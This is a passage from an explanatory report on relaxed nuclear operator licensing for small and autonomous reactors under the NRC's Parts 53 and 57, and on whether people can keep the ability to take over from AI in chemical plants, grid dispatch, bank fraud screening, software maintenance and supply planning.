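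For a five-megawatt reactor, the minimum crew would cost more than three times as much per unit of electricity as a large plant spends on fuel, capital and operations together. Developers of such reactors therefore need smaller crews, one crew for several reactors, or permission to run with nobody at the controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the new rules for advanced reactors, which cover staffing among other things, to save industry and the agency a net $152 million over 66 years, discounted at 7% a year.

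## Where regulators are relaxing the requirements

The NRC is starting to allow smaller crews and lighter operator licensing at reactors whose safety does not depend on their operators. The reasoning rests on credited human actions, which are the actions a plant's safety analysis relies on people to take, such as stopping a pump within 50 minutes. A plant with such actions needs people who can perform them, and the regulator needs evidence that they can. The case for individual licences, yearly tests and a fixed minimum crew is much weaker when the analysis credits no human actions.

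Small reactors can reach that point because they produce little decay heat. A reactor that generates 5 megawatts of electricity might make 15 megawatts of heat at full power. A day after shutdown it makes about 85 kilowatts, as much as 57 portable electric heaters. In many designs that heat can escape through the reactor vessel wall into the surrounding air. The 3,000-megawatt reactor described earlier still makes 17 megawatts after a day, and somebody has to keep supplying it with water.

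### Twelve reactors and three operators

The Oregon company NuScale won the first approval for a much smaller crew. Its original design had up to twelve small pressurised water reactors, called modules, each generating 50 megawatts, in a shared pool of water below ground. Water circulates through each core without pumps, and if the plant loses power, valves move to let heat flow into the pool. NuScale's analysis of the accidents the plant must withstand does not rely on operators taking any action.

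The NRC's table of minimum crews has no entry for more than two reactors in one control room, so NuScale had to propose its own number. It first proposed six licensed operators for twelve reactor modules, then later proposed three and dropped the separate technical adviser, a post created in the reforms after Three Mile Island. The NRC approved the smaller crew in 2021 and certified the reactor design in January 2023.

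NuScale supported its staffing plans with simulator tests, in which three-person crews coped with demanding scenarios. Its engineers chose the scenarios by analysing the operators' tasks to find the situations that would keep a crew busiest, such as faults at several modules at once. Crews worked through them in a simulator of the shared control room while observers recorded whether they finished the important tasks in time, how heavy they found the workload and how well they kept track of the plant.

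These tests are reasonable evidence that three people can handle the workload. They are weaker evidence that three people can handle surprises, because only a few crews took part, the company designed the scenarios, and it had no real plant to check its simulator against. But a crew's mistake should matter less at this plant than at an older one, because the modules can cool themselves.

At the pay assumed in the last section, three continuously staffed seats cost about $3.5 million a year. Spread over twelve modules, that is about 71 cents per megawatt-hour, compared with $11 if each module had its own crew of four. No US plant has yet made these savings, because the utilities behind the first NuScale plant, in Idaho, cancelled it in November 2023. In May 2025 the NRC approved a later version of the NuScale design, with six modules of 77 megawatts each.

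### Part 53 and self-reliant plants

NuScale needed special treatment because the older rules were written for large reactors. Part 53 offers similar relief to any advanced reactor that qualifies. It took effect on April 29, 2026, according to *Part 57*, an analysis by the Breakthrough Institute, a California research group that favours nuclear power.

The NRC's term for a plant that qualifies is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility". The eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five conditions, which the NRC checks when it approves the plant's operating licence:

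1. The plant meets the NRC's basic safety limits without relying on anybody to act.
2. A risk assessment, which examines how accidents could develop and how likely they are, shows that the plant can handle them without human action.
3. When the designers list the functions needed for safety and assign each one to people, machines or natural processes, they do not rely on people for any of them.
4. The plant responds to accidents using only safety features that no credible human error could disable, and that would not need anyone to work them by hand after an equipment failure.
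5. Defence in depth, the practice of adding further protection in case the first fails, does not depend on any important human action either.

The fourth condition is the most demanding. Three Mile Island would have failed it because the crew could turn off the emergency pumps. Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 would probably have failed it too, because operators or a loss of power could close the valves of its isolation condensers. A designer can meet the condition with cooling that has no valves to close, or with engineered protection against human mistakes.

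Analysts have to decide which operator mistakes are "credible", and their widely differing estimates for the Halden crews suggest that they are not very good at this. Physical protection against a mistake is therefore much better evidence of safety than a calculation that the mistake is unlikely.

Plants that fail any of the conditions need individually licensed operators, but these plants still get more freedom than existing ones. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program*, they propose their own examination methods. Each operator must pass a requalification examination at least every 24 months, with no separate yearly operating test. The simulator must be realistic enough for operators to learn and demonstrate the skills they need, but parts of the real plant can be used instead. The NRC still approves the training programme and reviews each licensing examination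 in advance. It then either gives the examination itself or lets the plant give it, and may send someone to watch.

A self-reliant plant follows separate, lighter rules. Its operators are generally licensed, meaning one blanket licence covers everyone who qualifies through the plant's own programme, without individual applications to the NRC. The plant does not need senior operators either. A generally licensed operator can supervise refuelling, a job that requires a senior operator at other plants.

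Part 53 also permits load following, which the older rules prohibit. In load following, a reactor changes its output automatically in response to outside signals, such as demand on the grid. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, a licensed operator, an automated control system, or a protection system set to act earlier than usual must be able to immediately refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. Any one of the three is enough, so a reactor could change power without a person approving the changes.

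### Part 57 and microreactors

Microreactor developers want to go further. They hope to build reactors in factories and place them at mines, military bases and remote towns, often with very few staff. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on May 1, proposes a new Part 57 for them. The agency's cost estimate assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. If each ran one reactor with the older rules' minimum crew of about 23 employees, they would need more than 50,000 licensed operators, compared with about 3,600 in the whole American power industry now.

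To qualify as a microreactor under the proposal, a design has to pass two tests and show features such as passive cooling and a chain reaction that weakens as power rises. The proposal does not define a microreactor by its power.

The first test limits the radiation dose from an accident to 1 rem. The applicant assumes an accident that damages the barriers around the fuel, and calculates the dose to a person who stays at the worst spot outside the plant for the whole accident without taking shelter. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural sources and medical care. The older siting rule for large reactors allows 25 rem over the worst two hours at the plant's boundary.

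Applicants could base the calculation on either a "maximum hypothetical accident", which is a severe release however unlikely, or a "maximum credible accident", which leaves out events analysts consider unrealistic. The second method takes more work but can justify a smaller site. The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could have different boundaries because their owners chose different methods.

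The second test limits each reactor to 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium, which restricts both the decay heat and the amount of radioactive material that could escape. By the NRC's calculations, large American reactors start a fuel cycle with 71 to 154 tons. The smaller and more unusual designs it studied had at most 9.3 tons, except for one large molten-salt design with 43. The Breakthrough Institute notes that NuScale's module would meet the limit, but two other well-known small designs, GE Vernova's BWRX-300 and TerraPower's Natrium, would exceed it.

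Part 57 would then divide the qualifying plants into operator-dependent plants, where somebody has to act to keep the dose below 1 rem, and operator-independent plants, where nobody does. The table compares both kinds with existing large plants, using the proposal and *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57*, a summary for the NRC's safety advisers by Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy (2026).

| | Existing large plants | Operator-dependent plants | Operator-independent plants |
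|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Individual | Individual | Blanket licence; the plant sends the NRC a list of names each year |
| First examination | NRC approves it and gives the operating test | NRC approves it; the plant may give it | NRC approves the methods; the plant gives it |
| Later tests | Operating test every year, written examination every two years | One examination every two years, with methods the plant proposes | Methods the plant proposes |
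| Medical examination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simulator | Full-scope | Partial simulator or the plant itself may be enough | Partial simulator or the plant itself may be enough |
| Crew size | Fixed minimum | Plan that the NRC approves | Plan that the NRC approves |

The definition of an operator-independent plant is looser than Part 53's five conditions. It covers actions people must take, but has no separate condition on harmful actions they might take, such as those operators took at Three Mile Island.

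The dose test may close this gap. If the assumed release is truly the worst possible, the dose stays below 1 rem whatever the operators do. The test is weaker for a plant that uses the maximum credible accident, because its analysts could leave out a mistake that they think nobody would make. The NRC considers credible mistakes in the part of the proposal on drug testing and fatigue, and it asked the public how a plant should rule them out. The final rule would be safer if it applied the same check to operator licensing.

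Dropping the full-scope simulator is easy to defend at an operator-independent plant but harder at an operator-dependent one, where someone must act to keep the dose within the limit. A crew can practise a normal startup on the real reactor, but not a serious accident. The plant would still have to show that its alternative teaches and tests the necessary skills, so the outcome depends on how strictly the NRC reviews that evidence.

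Cost is a good reason to drop the simulator for a single small reactor, but not for a large fleet. At the $2 million a year assumed in the last section, a full-scope simulator would add $49 per megawatt-hour to the cost of electricity from one 5-megawatt reactor. If 100 identical reactors shared the simulator, it would add 49 cents per megawatt-hour.

### Remote and autonomous operation

Part 57 would also allow people to run a reactor from another site, or let it run by itself. The applicant would have to describe the equipment that makes this possible. Staff at a remote control centre would come under the same rules on drug testing and working hours as staff at the plant. If a plant has nobody on site and uses more highly enriched fuel, its owner would have to check the fuel inventory at least every six months, instead of every twelve.

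The NRC calls remote and autonomous operation a "paradigm shift" and asked the public whether to allow it and what extra requirements it would need. According to its *Proposed Part 57* page, the agency also expects to inspect these plants through targeted visits, without full-time resident inspectors. An unstaffed reactor might then have no operator or inspector nearby.

Very small crews can be vulnerable to groupthink. The NRC warns that people in close-knit, isolated groups are prone to it and hesitate to challenge practices they consider unsafe. It suggests having someone outside the group watch by video. That person could notice obvious impairment, but may not know enough about the work to recognize a bad decision.

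Keeping operators in practice is even harder. The NRC expects that some of these plants could go for very long periods without anyone needing to adjust the reactor by hand. The blanket licence would still cover anyone whose job might one day require this. Each plant would need its own programme to keep them proficient, but there would be no national minimum like the 56 or 60 hours a quarter at existing plants. Bainbridge's argument applies strongly here, since an operator could hold the job for years without once controlling the reactor.

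### What the NRC would keep

The NRC would still require that people be able to intervene, even at plants that are supposed to be safe without intervention. Every Part 57 plant would need displays showing the state of its safety systems, any damage to the core, the condition of the barriers around the fuel, and radioactive leaks. The NRC adapted these display requirements from the ones it introduced after Three Mile Island. Operators would also need a way to shut the reactor down immediately by hand.

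A remote operator's shutdown command has to travel over a communications link, which could fail at the same time as the reactor's own controls. Designers could make the reactor shut down automatically if it loses the link, much as the control rods in an existing plant drop when the power is cut. An operator could also use a switch wired directly to the shutdown equipment, but only at a plant with staff on site.

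Generally licensed operators would also have authority to depart from the plant's licence conditions in an emergency, as senior operators do under section 50.54(x). The NRC does not expect generally licensed operators to have any part in keeping the plant safe, but it would grant them this authority because it "cannot predict every possible scenario".

That reasoning is sound, but it fits awkwardly with the lighter training rules. A safety analysis can show that nobody needs to act in the accidents it covers, but the emergency authority is for other accidents, the ones in which an operator most needs to understand the plant. Under Part 57, that operator could have the same authority as a senior operator without having taken an NRC examination. The consequences of a wrong decision should be small unless the 1 rem calculation is wrong, in which case the operator may be the last protection left.

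### Arguments over the lighter rules

The Breakthrough Institute argues that rules should be proportionate to the harm a reactor could cause. Large plants need extensive staffing because their accidents could be serious, but applying the same requirements to a tiny reactor adds cost and delay without adding much safety. High costs could also prevent people from building reactors that are safe enough. The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save industry and the agency a net $3.76 billion by reducing requests for exemptions. This is about 25 times its estimate for Part 53 at the same discount rate.

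Supporters of relaxing the requirements often point to research reactors, which universities have run for decades under lighter rules. These reactors are a fair precedent for smaller crews and simpler emergency plans, but a weaker one for general licensing, because the NRC still licenses their operators individually. Those licences require only four hours on duty each quarter, so they are not very burdensome.

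The Breakthrough Institute has reservations about its own position. It points out that remote and autonomous operation could remove some human errors while creating new ways to fail, and would change how people detect and diagnose problems. It wants the NRC to explain what would replace resident inspectors, and it wants to know how a plant would show, over its whole life, that operator action is still unnecessary. A design that passes the test when new could later lose some of its natural cooling through corrosion, blocked air passages or a badly planned modification.

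The attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia objected more strongly. In their *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), they describe many of the designs as "largely untested and experimental". They say applicants could choose their own definitions, design standards and quality assurance programmes, which would leave few fixed standards for anyone else to check. They argue that if the NRC does not yet know enough to set detailed criteria for each type of reactor, it should slow down and apply stricter rules until it does.

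The critics complain mainly about design standards, environmental review and nuclear waste, but their point about untested designs matters just as much for operators. The NRC can relax operator licensing only because an analysis shows that the reactor does not need operators, and for a new design, that analysis has little or no operating experience behind it. The NRC responds that applicants must use conservative assumptions and support their claims with analysis, tests, prototypes or operating experience. A rule completed in October 2026 may help by letting applicants use data from government demonstration reactors (Hale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*).

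A reasonable compromise would be to keep individual licences and NRC examinations for the first few reactors of each design, and relax them once those reactors have run for several years. NRC licensing and the related paperwork cost about $18,000 a year per operator at existing plants, which is small compared with an operator's pay. Waiting to relax the requirements would therefore cost a developer relatively little, as long as the NRC still allowed a smaller crew.

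### The pending rules

The final Part 57 rule is late. An executive order of May 2025 set a deadline of November 23, 2026, but as of September 1 the NRC planned the rule for January 26, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance. The NRC does not appear to have published it by early December.

A separate proposal from September 2026 would change the rules for existing plants too. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026) lists Part 55, which covers operators' licences, among the regulations the proposal would amend. The NRC's summary, as gHale reports it, describes the relevant change only as added flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The change could be as minor as the simpler renewals Duke Energy requested, or it could be a more important change to training or examinations.

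The argument for relaxing the rules at a microreactor does not carry over to a large plant. The safety analyses for existing reactors still count on operators to take certain actions, and decay heat can melt the core if it isn't removed. Reducing paperwork at these plants would be harmless, but weakening the tests would need a different justification.

| Rule | What it would change for operators | Status in early December 2026 |
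|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | General licences at self-reliant plants | In force since April 29 |
| Part 57 | General licences, remote and autonomous operation at low-dose plants | Proposed May 1; final rule planned for January 26, 2027 |
| September proposal, docket NRC-2025-1138 | Part 55 licensing, including at existing plants | Final rule planned for March 31, 2027 |
| Security proposal | Part 26, which covers drug testing and fatigue | Proposed June 26; final rule planned for January 12, 2027 |

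These dates could easily slip again. In February, the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) scheduled the September proposal to become final by November 23, four months earlier than the current plan.

### AI in reactor control

"Autonomous" in these rules can describe a system that doesn't use AI. A conventional controller with fixed logic could start a simple reactor, hold its power steady and shut it down. Engineers can read that logic and test it against each expected condition. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from training data, so it is harder to show how it will respond to a condition that wasn't in the data.

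AI control of reactors is still mostly experimental. In 2022, Idaho National Laboratory connected a digital twin, a computer model updated with live measurements, to a test rig that imitated part of a microreactor. The software predicted temperatures and adjusted the heating by itself. The rig used electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, so the test showed that the control loop could work but not that it would be safe on a reactor.

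In 2025, researchers at the University of Michigan trained AI controllers to make a simulated microreactor follow changes in demand. In the simulation, the controllers tracked demand more closely than a conventional controller did. This is promising for load following, but any important error in the simulation could carry over to a real plant.

AI is closer to everyday use as an assistant that does not operate the reactor controls. In 2024, the Diablo Canyon plant in California began introducing a generative AI tool that searches its technical documents. Argonne National Laboratory has developed a diagnostic program that compares readings from different sensors to find faults and uses a language model to explain its conclusions.

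A good diagnostic assistant could help in cases like the one at Halden, where crews missed a leaking valve because of a single false reading. It could compare that reading with temperatures and pressures elsewhere and point out the conflict. But operators who get used to correct advice may stop checking the readings themselves, which would make them less likely to notice when the assistant is wrong. Plants could test this by giving crews simulator scenarios in which the assistant makes a convincing mistake.

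Regulators have so far distinguished AI systems by their degree of autonomy. The NRC's AI strategy for 2023 to 2027 separates systems that inform human decisions, systems that decide under human supervision, and systems that act without human involvement. In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint principles that recommend more caution as AI systems become more autonomous and their failures more harmful. Part 57 would go further by giving developers a legal route to unsupervised operation. But when the NRC asked the public about autonomous operation, it did not mention AI or ask how to test a system that learned its behaviour from data.

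At existing plants, an AI system may advise an operator, but a licensed person has to work the controls. Part 53's load-following rule offers a cautious way to give AI more control. An AI controller could adjust the power within a limited range, while a separate, conventional protection system with stricter settings blocks any dangerous change. The protection system would not need to interpret the AI's decisions, and engineers could test it in the usual way.

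This arrangement still leaves the risk of common-cause failure. If hundreds of factory-built reactors run the same AI model, one error or bad update could shut them all down on the same day. The reactors might cool themselves safely and pass the 1 rem test while the mines and remote towns that depend on them lose heat and electricity. Part 57's dose test covers harm from radiation, so a plant could qualify as operator-independent even if its customers need someone who can restart it.

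## Which AI-run functions are enough like a reactor

Reactor crews train mainly to stop the reactor safely, which is a different job from keeping it running without the automation. Anyone who wants to copy the nuclear arrangement elsewhere has to decide which of these jobs people would do.

### Stopping safely and carrying on

In an emergency, a reactor crew can stop generating electricity and is not expected to continue by hand. This is possible because grid operators keep spare generating capacity ready for the loss of a large power station, and other stations replace the missing power within minutes.

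On April 28, 2025, the grid failed across Spain and Portugal. The Spanish reactors that were running scrammed, and diesel generators powered their cooling. The reactors stayed safe, but they couldn't supply electricity to the people who needed it.

A human fallback is the people, equipment and procedures that can either stop a function safely or keep it running when its automation fails or people no longer trust it. Stopping the function usually takes a small crew, a working switch and a clear rule about when to use it, but keeping it running takes enough people to do the AI's work, and having that many may be impossible if the AI has been doing the work of thousands.

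Many functions need only a safe stop. If a shop turns off the AI that chooses its advertisements, it loses some sales, but nobody gets hurt. Such a function resembles the self-reliant plants of section 53.800, which stay safe when nobody acts. Some economic functions, however, have no backup like the one the grid provides when a reactor shuts down. If a customer's bank is down, for example, no other company can pay wages out of the customer's account.

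### Seven features the nuclear regime depends on

Licensing and requalification work as well as they do partly because nuclear plants have seven convenient features, and few other industries have them all.

A reactor has a known safe state, shut down with its fuel covered and cooled, and every emergency procedure leads there. In a function with no such state, an operator who stops trusting the automation has to choose under pressure between two kinds of harm.

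The physics of water and steam also doesn't change, so a good simulator stays useful. When the outcome depends on people who react to one another, such as traders or fraudsters, a simulator reproduces only its designers' guesses about how they will behave. Crews who train on it can become confident in the wrong lesson, as Three Mile Island's operators did in training at Lynchburg.

Reactor crews usually have minutes or hours to act. If all the damage happens in a few seconds, even a well-trained crew cannot prevent it. Designers then have to rely on automatic barriers, and people can only repair the damage afterwards.

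The manual controls at a nuclear plant are at least partly independent of the protection software. Companies that use AI can easily lose this independence by running their AI agents, staff logins and manual control screens on the same cloud service, where one fault could stop them all.

Nuclear plants are few and change slowly, so an instructor can spend years getting to know one, and its owner can use the same simulator for a long time. Examiners could visit only a few sites if there were tens of thousands, and the course would be out of date if the equipment changed every week.

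A single regulator, the NRC, can order a plant to stop, so owners take training seriously even when money is short. Without the threat of a shutdown, a company that pays for practice has to compete with companies that don't. But the threat is believable only if society can manage without the function for a while, as it can with one reactor. A regulator would find it much harder to shut down a country's main payment system.

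A large reactor also earns enough to pay for operator licensing and simulator requalification, but a very small one does not. If a function earns too little to pay for a human fallback, its owners will cut the fallback or give up the function.

If a function has many sites or little revenue, the regime is more expensive or harder to enforce. It is more serious if the function lacks a safe state, enough time or independent controls, because even a well-funded crew could then fail to take control. The table gives a rough judgement of how four functions compare.

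| Feature | Chemical plant | Grid dispatch | Payments and fraud screening | Software maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Shut down and isolate the unit | None for the grid as a whole | None; holding and releasing payments can both do harm | Freeze changes for hours or days |
| Realistic simulator | Yes | Yes | Partly; criminals adapt | Test copy of the real system |
| Time to act | Often minutes or hours | Seconds in a collapse, hours afterwards | Seconds for an instant payment | Usually hours or days |
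| Independent controls | Usually | Usually | Often weakened by shared suppliers | Possible, but each company decides |
| Few, stable sites | Thousands, fairly stable | Few, fairly stable | Hundreds of firms, changing often | Very many, changing daily |
| Regulator able to stop it | Yes, though agencies share the work | Only in theory | Yes for one bank, hardly for all | None for most companies |
| Enough revenue | Usually | Yes | Yes at large banks | Varies |

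### A chemical plant under AI process control

AI already directly controls part of one large gas plant. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), the Japanese automation company Yokogawa installed several AI agents at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents run the unit that removes acid gases, mainly carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. A liquid called an amine absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the amine to drive them out so that the plant can reuse the amine. The agents learned to control the unit by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

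Cook (2025) reports that the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed less manual intervention. These results come from the companies involved and apply to only one unit, but they are large enough to interest operators of other plants.

Of the four functions, running a chemical plant is the closest match to running a reactor. Operators can shut off the incoming gas and isolate the unit, but they still have to contain the hydrogen sulphide already inside. Plants of this kind normally also have a separate safety system with fixed logic that closes valves when readings pass set limits, much like a reactor's protection system.

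Operators also have a useful step between AI and manual control. *Yokogawa implements agentic AI for Aramco* (Payne, 2025) describes how Yokogawa connected the agents to its standard production control system. If conventional control loops remain available underneath, an operator who distrusts the AI can return to them without working every valve by hand. The plant would lose the savings in steam and power but could go on treating gas, so the fallback would cost little even if the plant had to stay in service.

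*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries, advises owners to let AI-enabled processes revert to traditional automation or manual control. It recommends that owners set thresholds for dropping the AI, such as poor performance, and negotiate contracts that let operators disable AI features. It also warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

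Yokogawa built a simulator of the plant to train and test the agents before connecting them. An owner could save money by training operators on the same simulator, but this would create a new common-cause failure. For example, the amine can foam and stop absorbing gas properly. If the simulator models this familiar problem incorrectly, the AI might handle real foaming badly, and the operators taking over would have learned from the same faulty model. Owners could reduce this risk by checking the simulator against recordings of real disturbances and having instructors write some scenarios that the AI never trained on.

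Yokogawa defines this kind of AI as able to handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent", according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. That limit is a good reason to keep people who can run the unit without the AI.

US rules require much less of chemical plant operators than of reactor operators. The federal process safety standard for highly hazardous chemicals requires refresher training at least every three years, but it doesn't require each operator to hold a federal licence or pass a yearly operating test. Most of the nuclear regime could work at large, dangerous chemical plants, so the main obstacles are cost and the number of sites.

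### Electricity grid dispatch

Dispatch means deciding, minute by minute, how much each power station should generate so that supply matches demand. AI mostly advises the people who do this. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025) describes machine learning at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, as decision support that gives operators information and recommendations. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, offers a tool that sorts control-room alarms and answers questions about them in plain English (EPRI, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US energy department is funding more tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

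For now, operators can therefore drop the AI and keep using conventional dispatch software, though it may be harder for them to tell when they should. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

Transmission grid operators already work under many of the same requirements as nuclear operators. In North America, they must pass an exam to be certified and keep their certificate through continuing training, some of it on simulators. Electrical networks obey well-understood physics, and a few control rooms cover very large areas.

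A grid has no equivalent of a scram. Shutting down the whole grid protects the equipment but leaves everyone without power, and a collapse can be too fast for people to stop. Digital Substation puts the main cascade in the 2025 Iberian blackout at about 90 seconds. Spain and Portugal lost all their mainland load, 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

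The blackout is a weak case for relying on manual control. The expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blamed many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that a lack of automation also played a role. Automatic equipment has to handle the first seconds, but people can prepare for the hours that follow, when they restart power stations and reconnect the network piece by piece.

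Grid operators could also practise running the grid without AI forecasts. Suppose demand is 50,000 megawatts, and losing the AI doubles the typical forecast error from 2% to 4%. To cover a typical error, operators would need 2,000 megawatts of reserve instead of 1,000. The extra reserve costs money, but customers keep their power. If the reserve runs short, operators can cut power to some areas in rotation while protecting hospitals. Grid companies already know how to provide this reduced service.

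Running the grid by hand may become harder each year as wind and solar power grow. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid operations*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed a small sample of 15 Nordic grid operators, who said that a more volatile system needs more active balancing. They regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need.

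### A bank's payments and fraud screening

Fraud screening software scores a payment and then releases it, blocks it or sends it to a person. AI agents already do some of this work. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the trade body techUK, describes AI agents detecting fraud in real time in live contact centres.

Few British financial firms give agents much freedom, though. The most detailed evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives these figures for the 105 firms that answered the full survey:

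- 80% had deployed AI agents.
- 46% had agents that could carry out actions within fixed rules.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy.
- No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as initiating payments or executing trades.

These figures probably understate how much payments depend on AI, because a machine-learning model can block a payment without being an agent. The FCA also expects agents to do more. According to its report *The Mills Review*, firms are moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

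When screening fails, a bank can hold all payments or release them unchecked. Holding them keeps money from thieves but also stops wages and house purchases. Releasing them avoids that disruption but lets fraud through, and an instant payment can be hard to recover once the thief has moved the money on. A bank has to decide in advance how much of each harm to accept.

Shared suppliers make an independent backup harder to arrange. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material, and the three largest cloud and computing providers account for 79% of the reported relationships. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, adds that only 24% of firms claim to understand these outside systems deeply, and 81% rely mainly on suppliers' assurances. One bad update could therefore affect several banks on the same day, including the one a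 customer would have used as a backup.

The Bank of England is using scenario analysis and simulations to study AI risks, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A simulation can show that many banks depend on the same supplier, but it is less likely to predict what criminals would do if they knew the screening was down.

### A fraud desk for five million payments

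People could not simply take over the AI's work. Suppose a bank handles five million payments a day, and a person needs three minutes to check one. One desk staffed around the clock could check only 480 a day.

| | Check every payment | Check only the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Payments checked each day | 5,000,000 | Up to 19,200 |
| Desks staffed around the clock | 10,417 | 40 |
| Employees, at 5.84 per desk | About 60,800 | About 234 |

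No bank would keep 60,800 people in reserve, so a bank's fallback has to be a reduced service. The bank could keep a simple set of fixed rules on separate equipment. The rules would release small payments and payments to accounts the customer has paid before, and hold large first-time payments for a person to check.

Suppose the rules hold 15,000 payments a day. The 40 desks can handle that many on average, but if a tenth of them arrive in the busiest hour, the desks will receive 1,500 payments and be able to check only 800. A payment arriving at the end of that hour would wait about 50 minutes. Criminals would also start splitting large thefts into small payments, so the bank would need a daily limit on the total sent to new accounts.

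This fallback would cost much less than 234 extra salaries if the bank already employed reviewers to check payments that the AI flags. These reviewers would do similar work every day, which is more practice than reactor operators get at handling accidents. The bank would mainly pay for the separate equipment and for training staff to work without the AI's scores.

### Software maintenance and supply planning

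AI agents have taken over software work much faster than work on power grids or payments. Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* reports that, across 65,000 organisations, the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that detectably came from agents rose from under 1% in February 2025 to 27.6% in April 2026. At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, AI generates more than 80% of the production code, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers.

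People do not always check the changes that AI agents write. Amplifying examined 268 such changes that public projects had accepted in mid-2026 and found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them. The sample is small, and private companies may review more carefully.

Software maintenance has a good safe state. A company can freeze all changes and go back to the last version that worked, and its programs will normally keep running while engineers decide what to do. This is enough for most faults, but not for a security hole that attackers are already using or for an error that is corrupting customers' records.

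Carrying on without agents is harder because too few engineers may understand the code. In AAIF's *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*, an engineer calls this problem "comprehension debt". With agents, an engineer can finish in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand the result well enough to fix it in the middle of the night.

Datadog, a software company, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, according to the same source. Suppose another company had that volume and its agents made every change eight times as fast, the ratio of two working days to two hours. Without agents, the same engineers could make only 1,250 changes a week. If 1,000 urgent repairs were needed each week, the company could just cope by postponing almost everything else. But if unfamiliar code slowed the engineers to half their old speed, they would make only 625 changes and fall behind by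 375 urgent repairs every week.

Engineers hired after the failure would take time to help, because they would not know the code either. The company could prepare by deciding which programs it cannot do without, such as billing and payroll, and requiring a person to understand each change to them. This would slow the agents' work on those programs somewhat, but the company would be able to repair the programs.

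Supply planning is similar, although there is less public evidence on how far agents run it. Suppose agents make 10 million decisions a day, setting how much of each of 50,000 products to send to each of a retailer's 200 shops. If people had to take over, fifty planners making 400 decisions each a day could order 1,000 essential products for 20 regional depots. Shops would have bread, milk and nappies but much less choice.

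The retailer would have to choose those products and agree simple allocations from depots to shops beforehand. Repeating last week's orders might work for a few days with tinned food, but it would waste fresh food or leave shelves empty when the weather changed. The planners would also need suppliers who still accept orders from a person, and suppliers that use agents too might not.

### Adopting parts of the regime separately

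A company can adopt some parts of the nuclear regime without a regulator, a full-scope simulator or licensed staff.

Independent controls are useful even without the rest. A bank could keep its fixed rules on equipment that its AI supplier does not run, and a software company could keep logins and release tools that work without its agents. A stop switch is the cheapest version, and using it takes little skill if the function has a safe state. Keeping the function running without the AI costs more, because it requires working data, equipment and instructions.

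Drills can also start immediately. A retailer could turn off its planning agents for one depot on a chosen day and count how many orders the staff complete. A bank could replay an old day's payments to its reviewers without moving real money. These tests will often uncover simple problems, such as an expired password or a supplier who no longer answers the phone. Grid operators should practise on a simulator, since a failed drill on the real network could cause a blackout.

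Companies would need to change the nuclear recency rule before copying it, because it gives full credit for quiet hours with the automation running. A software engineer who spent 60 hours a quarter approving an agent's changes would meet the same standard but learn little about working without the agent. A better rule would require unassisted work, perhaps one day a month, from everyone on the fallback rota.

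Individual licences are the hardest part to transfer. They suit jobs that stay much the same for years and in which one person's mistake can do serious harm. Grid operators already have something similar, and operators of the most dangerous chemical units would be reasonable candidates. A software engineer's licence to maintain one company's code could be out of date within months, and few regulators could afford to write the examinations.

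British banking has a partial alternative, in which regulators approve senior managers individually and can punish them personally. In 2023 they fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system in 2018. The threat of punishment gives managers a strong reason to pay for controls and drills, but it does not test whether anyone at the bank could do the work without its computers.

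## Whether people can stay able to take over from AI

Separate controls and drills are useful only if the people on the fallback rota can still do the work. Bainbridge expected automation to weaken this ability, and researchers have begun to test whether AI does so. Results range from a clear loss of ability to a clear gain, depending largely on how people use the AI.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

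The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Many hospitals already record how often doctors find an adenoma, a common precancerous growth, so researchers can compare a doctor's results before and after the hospital introduces the software.

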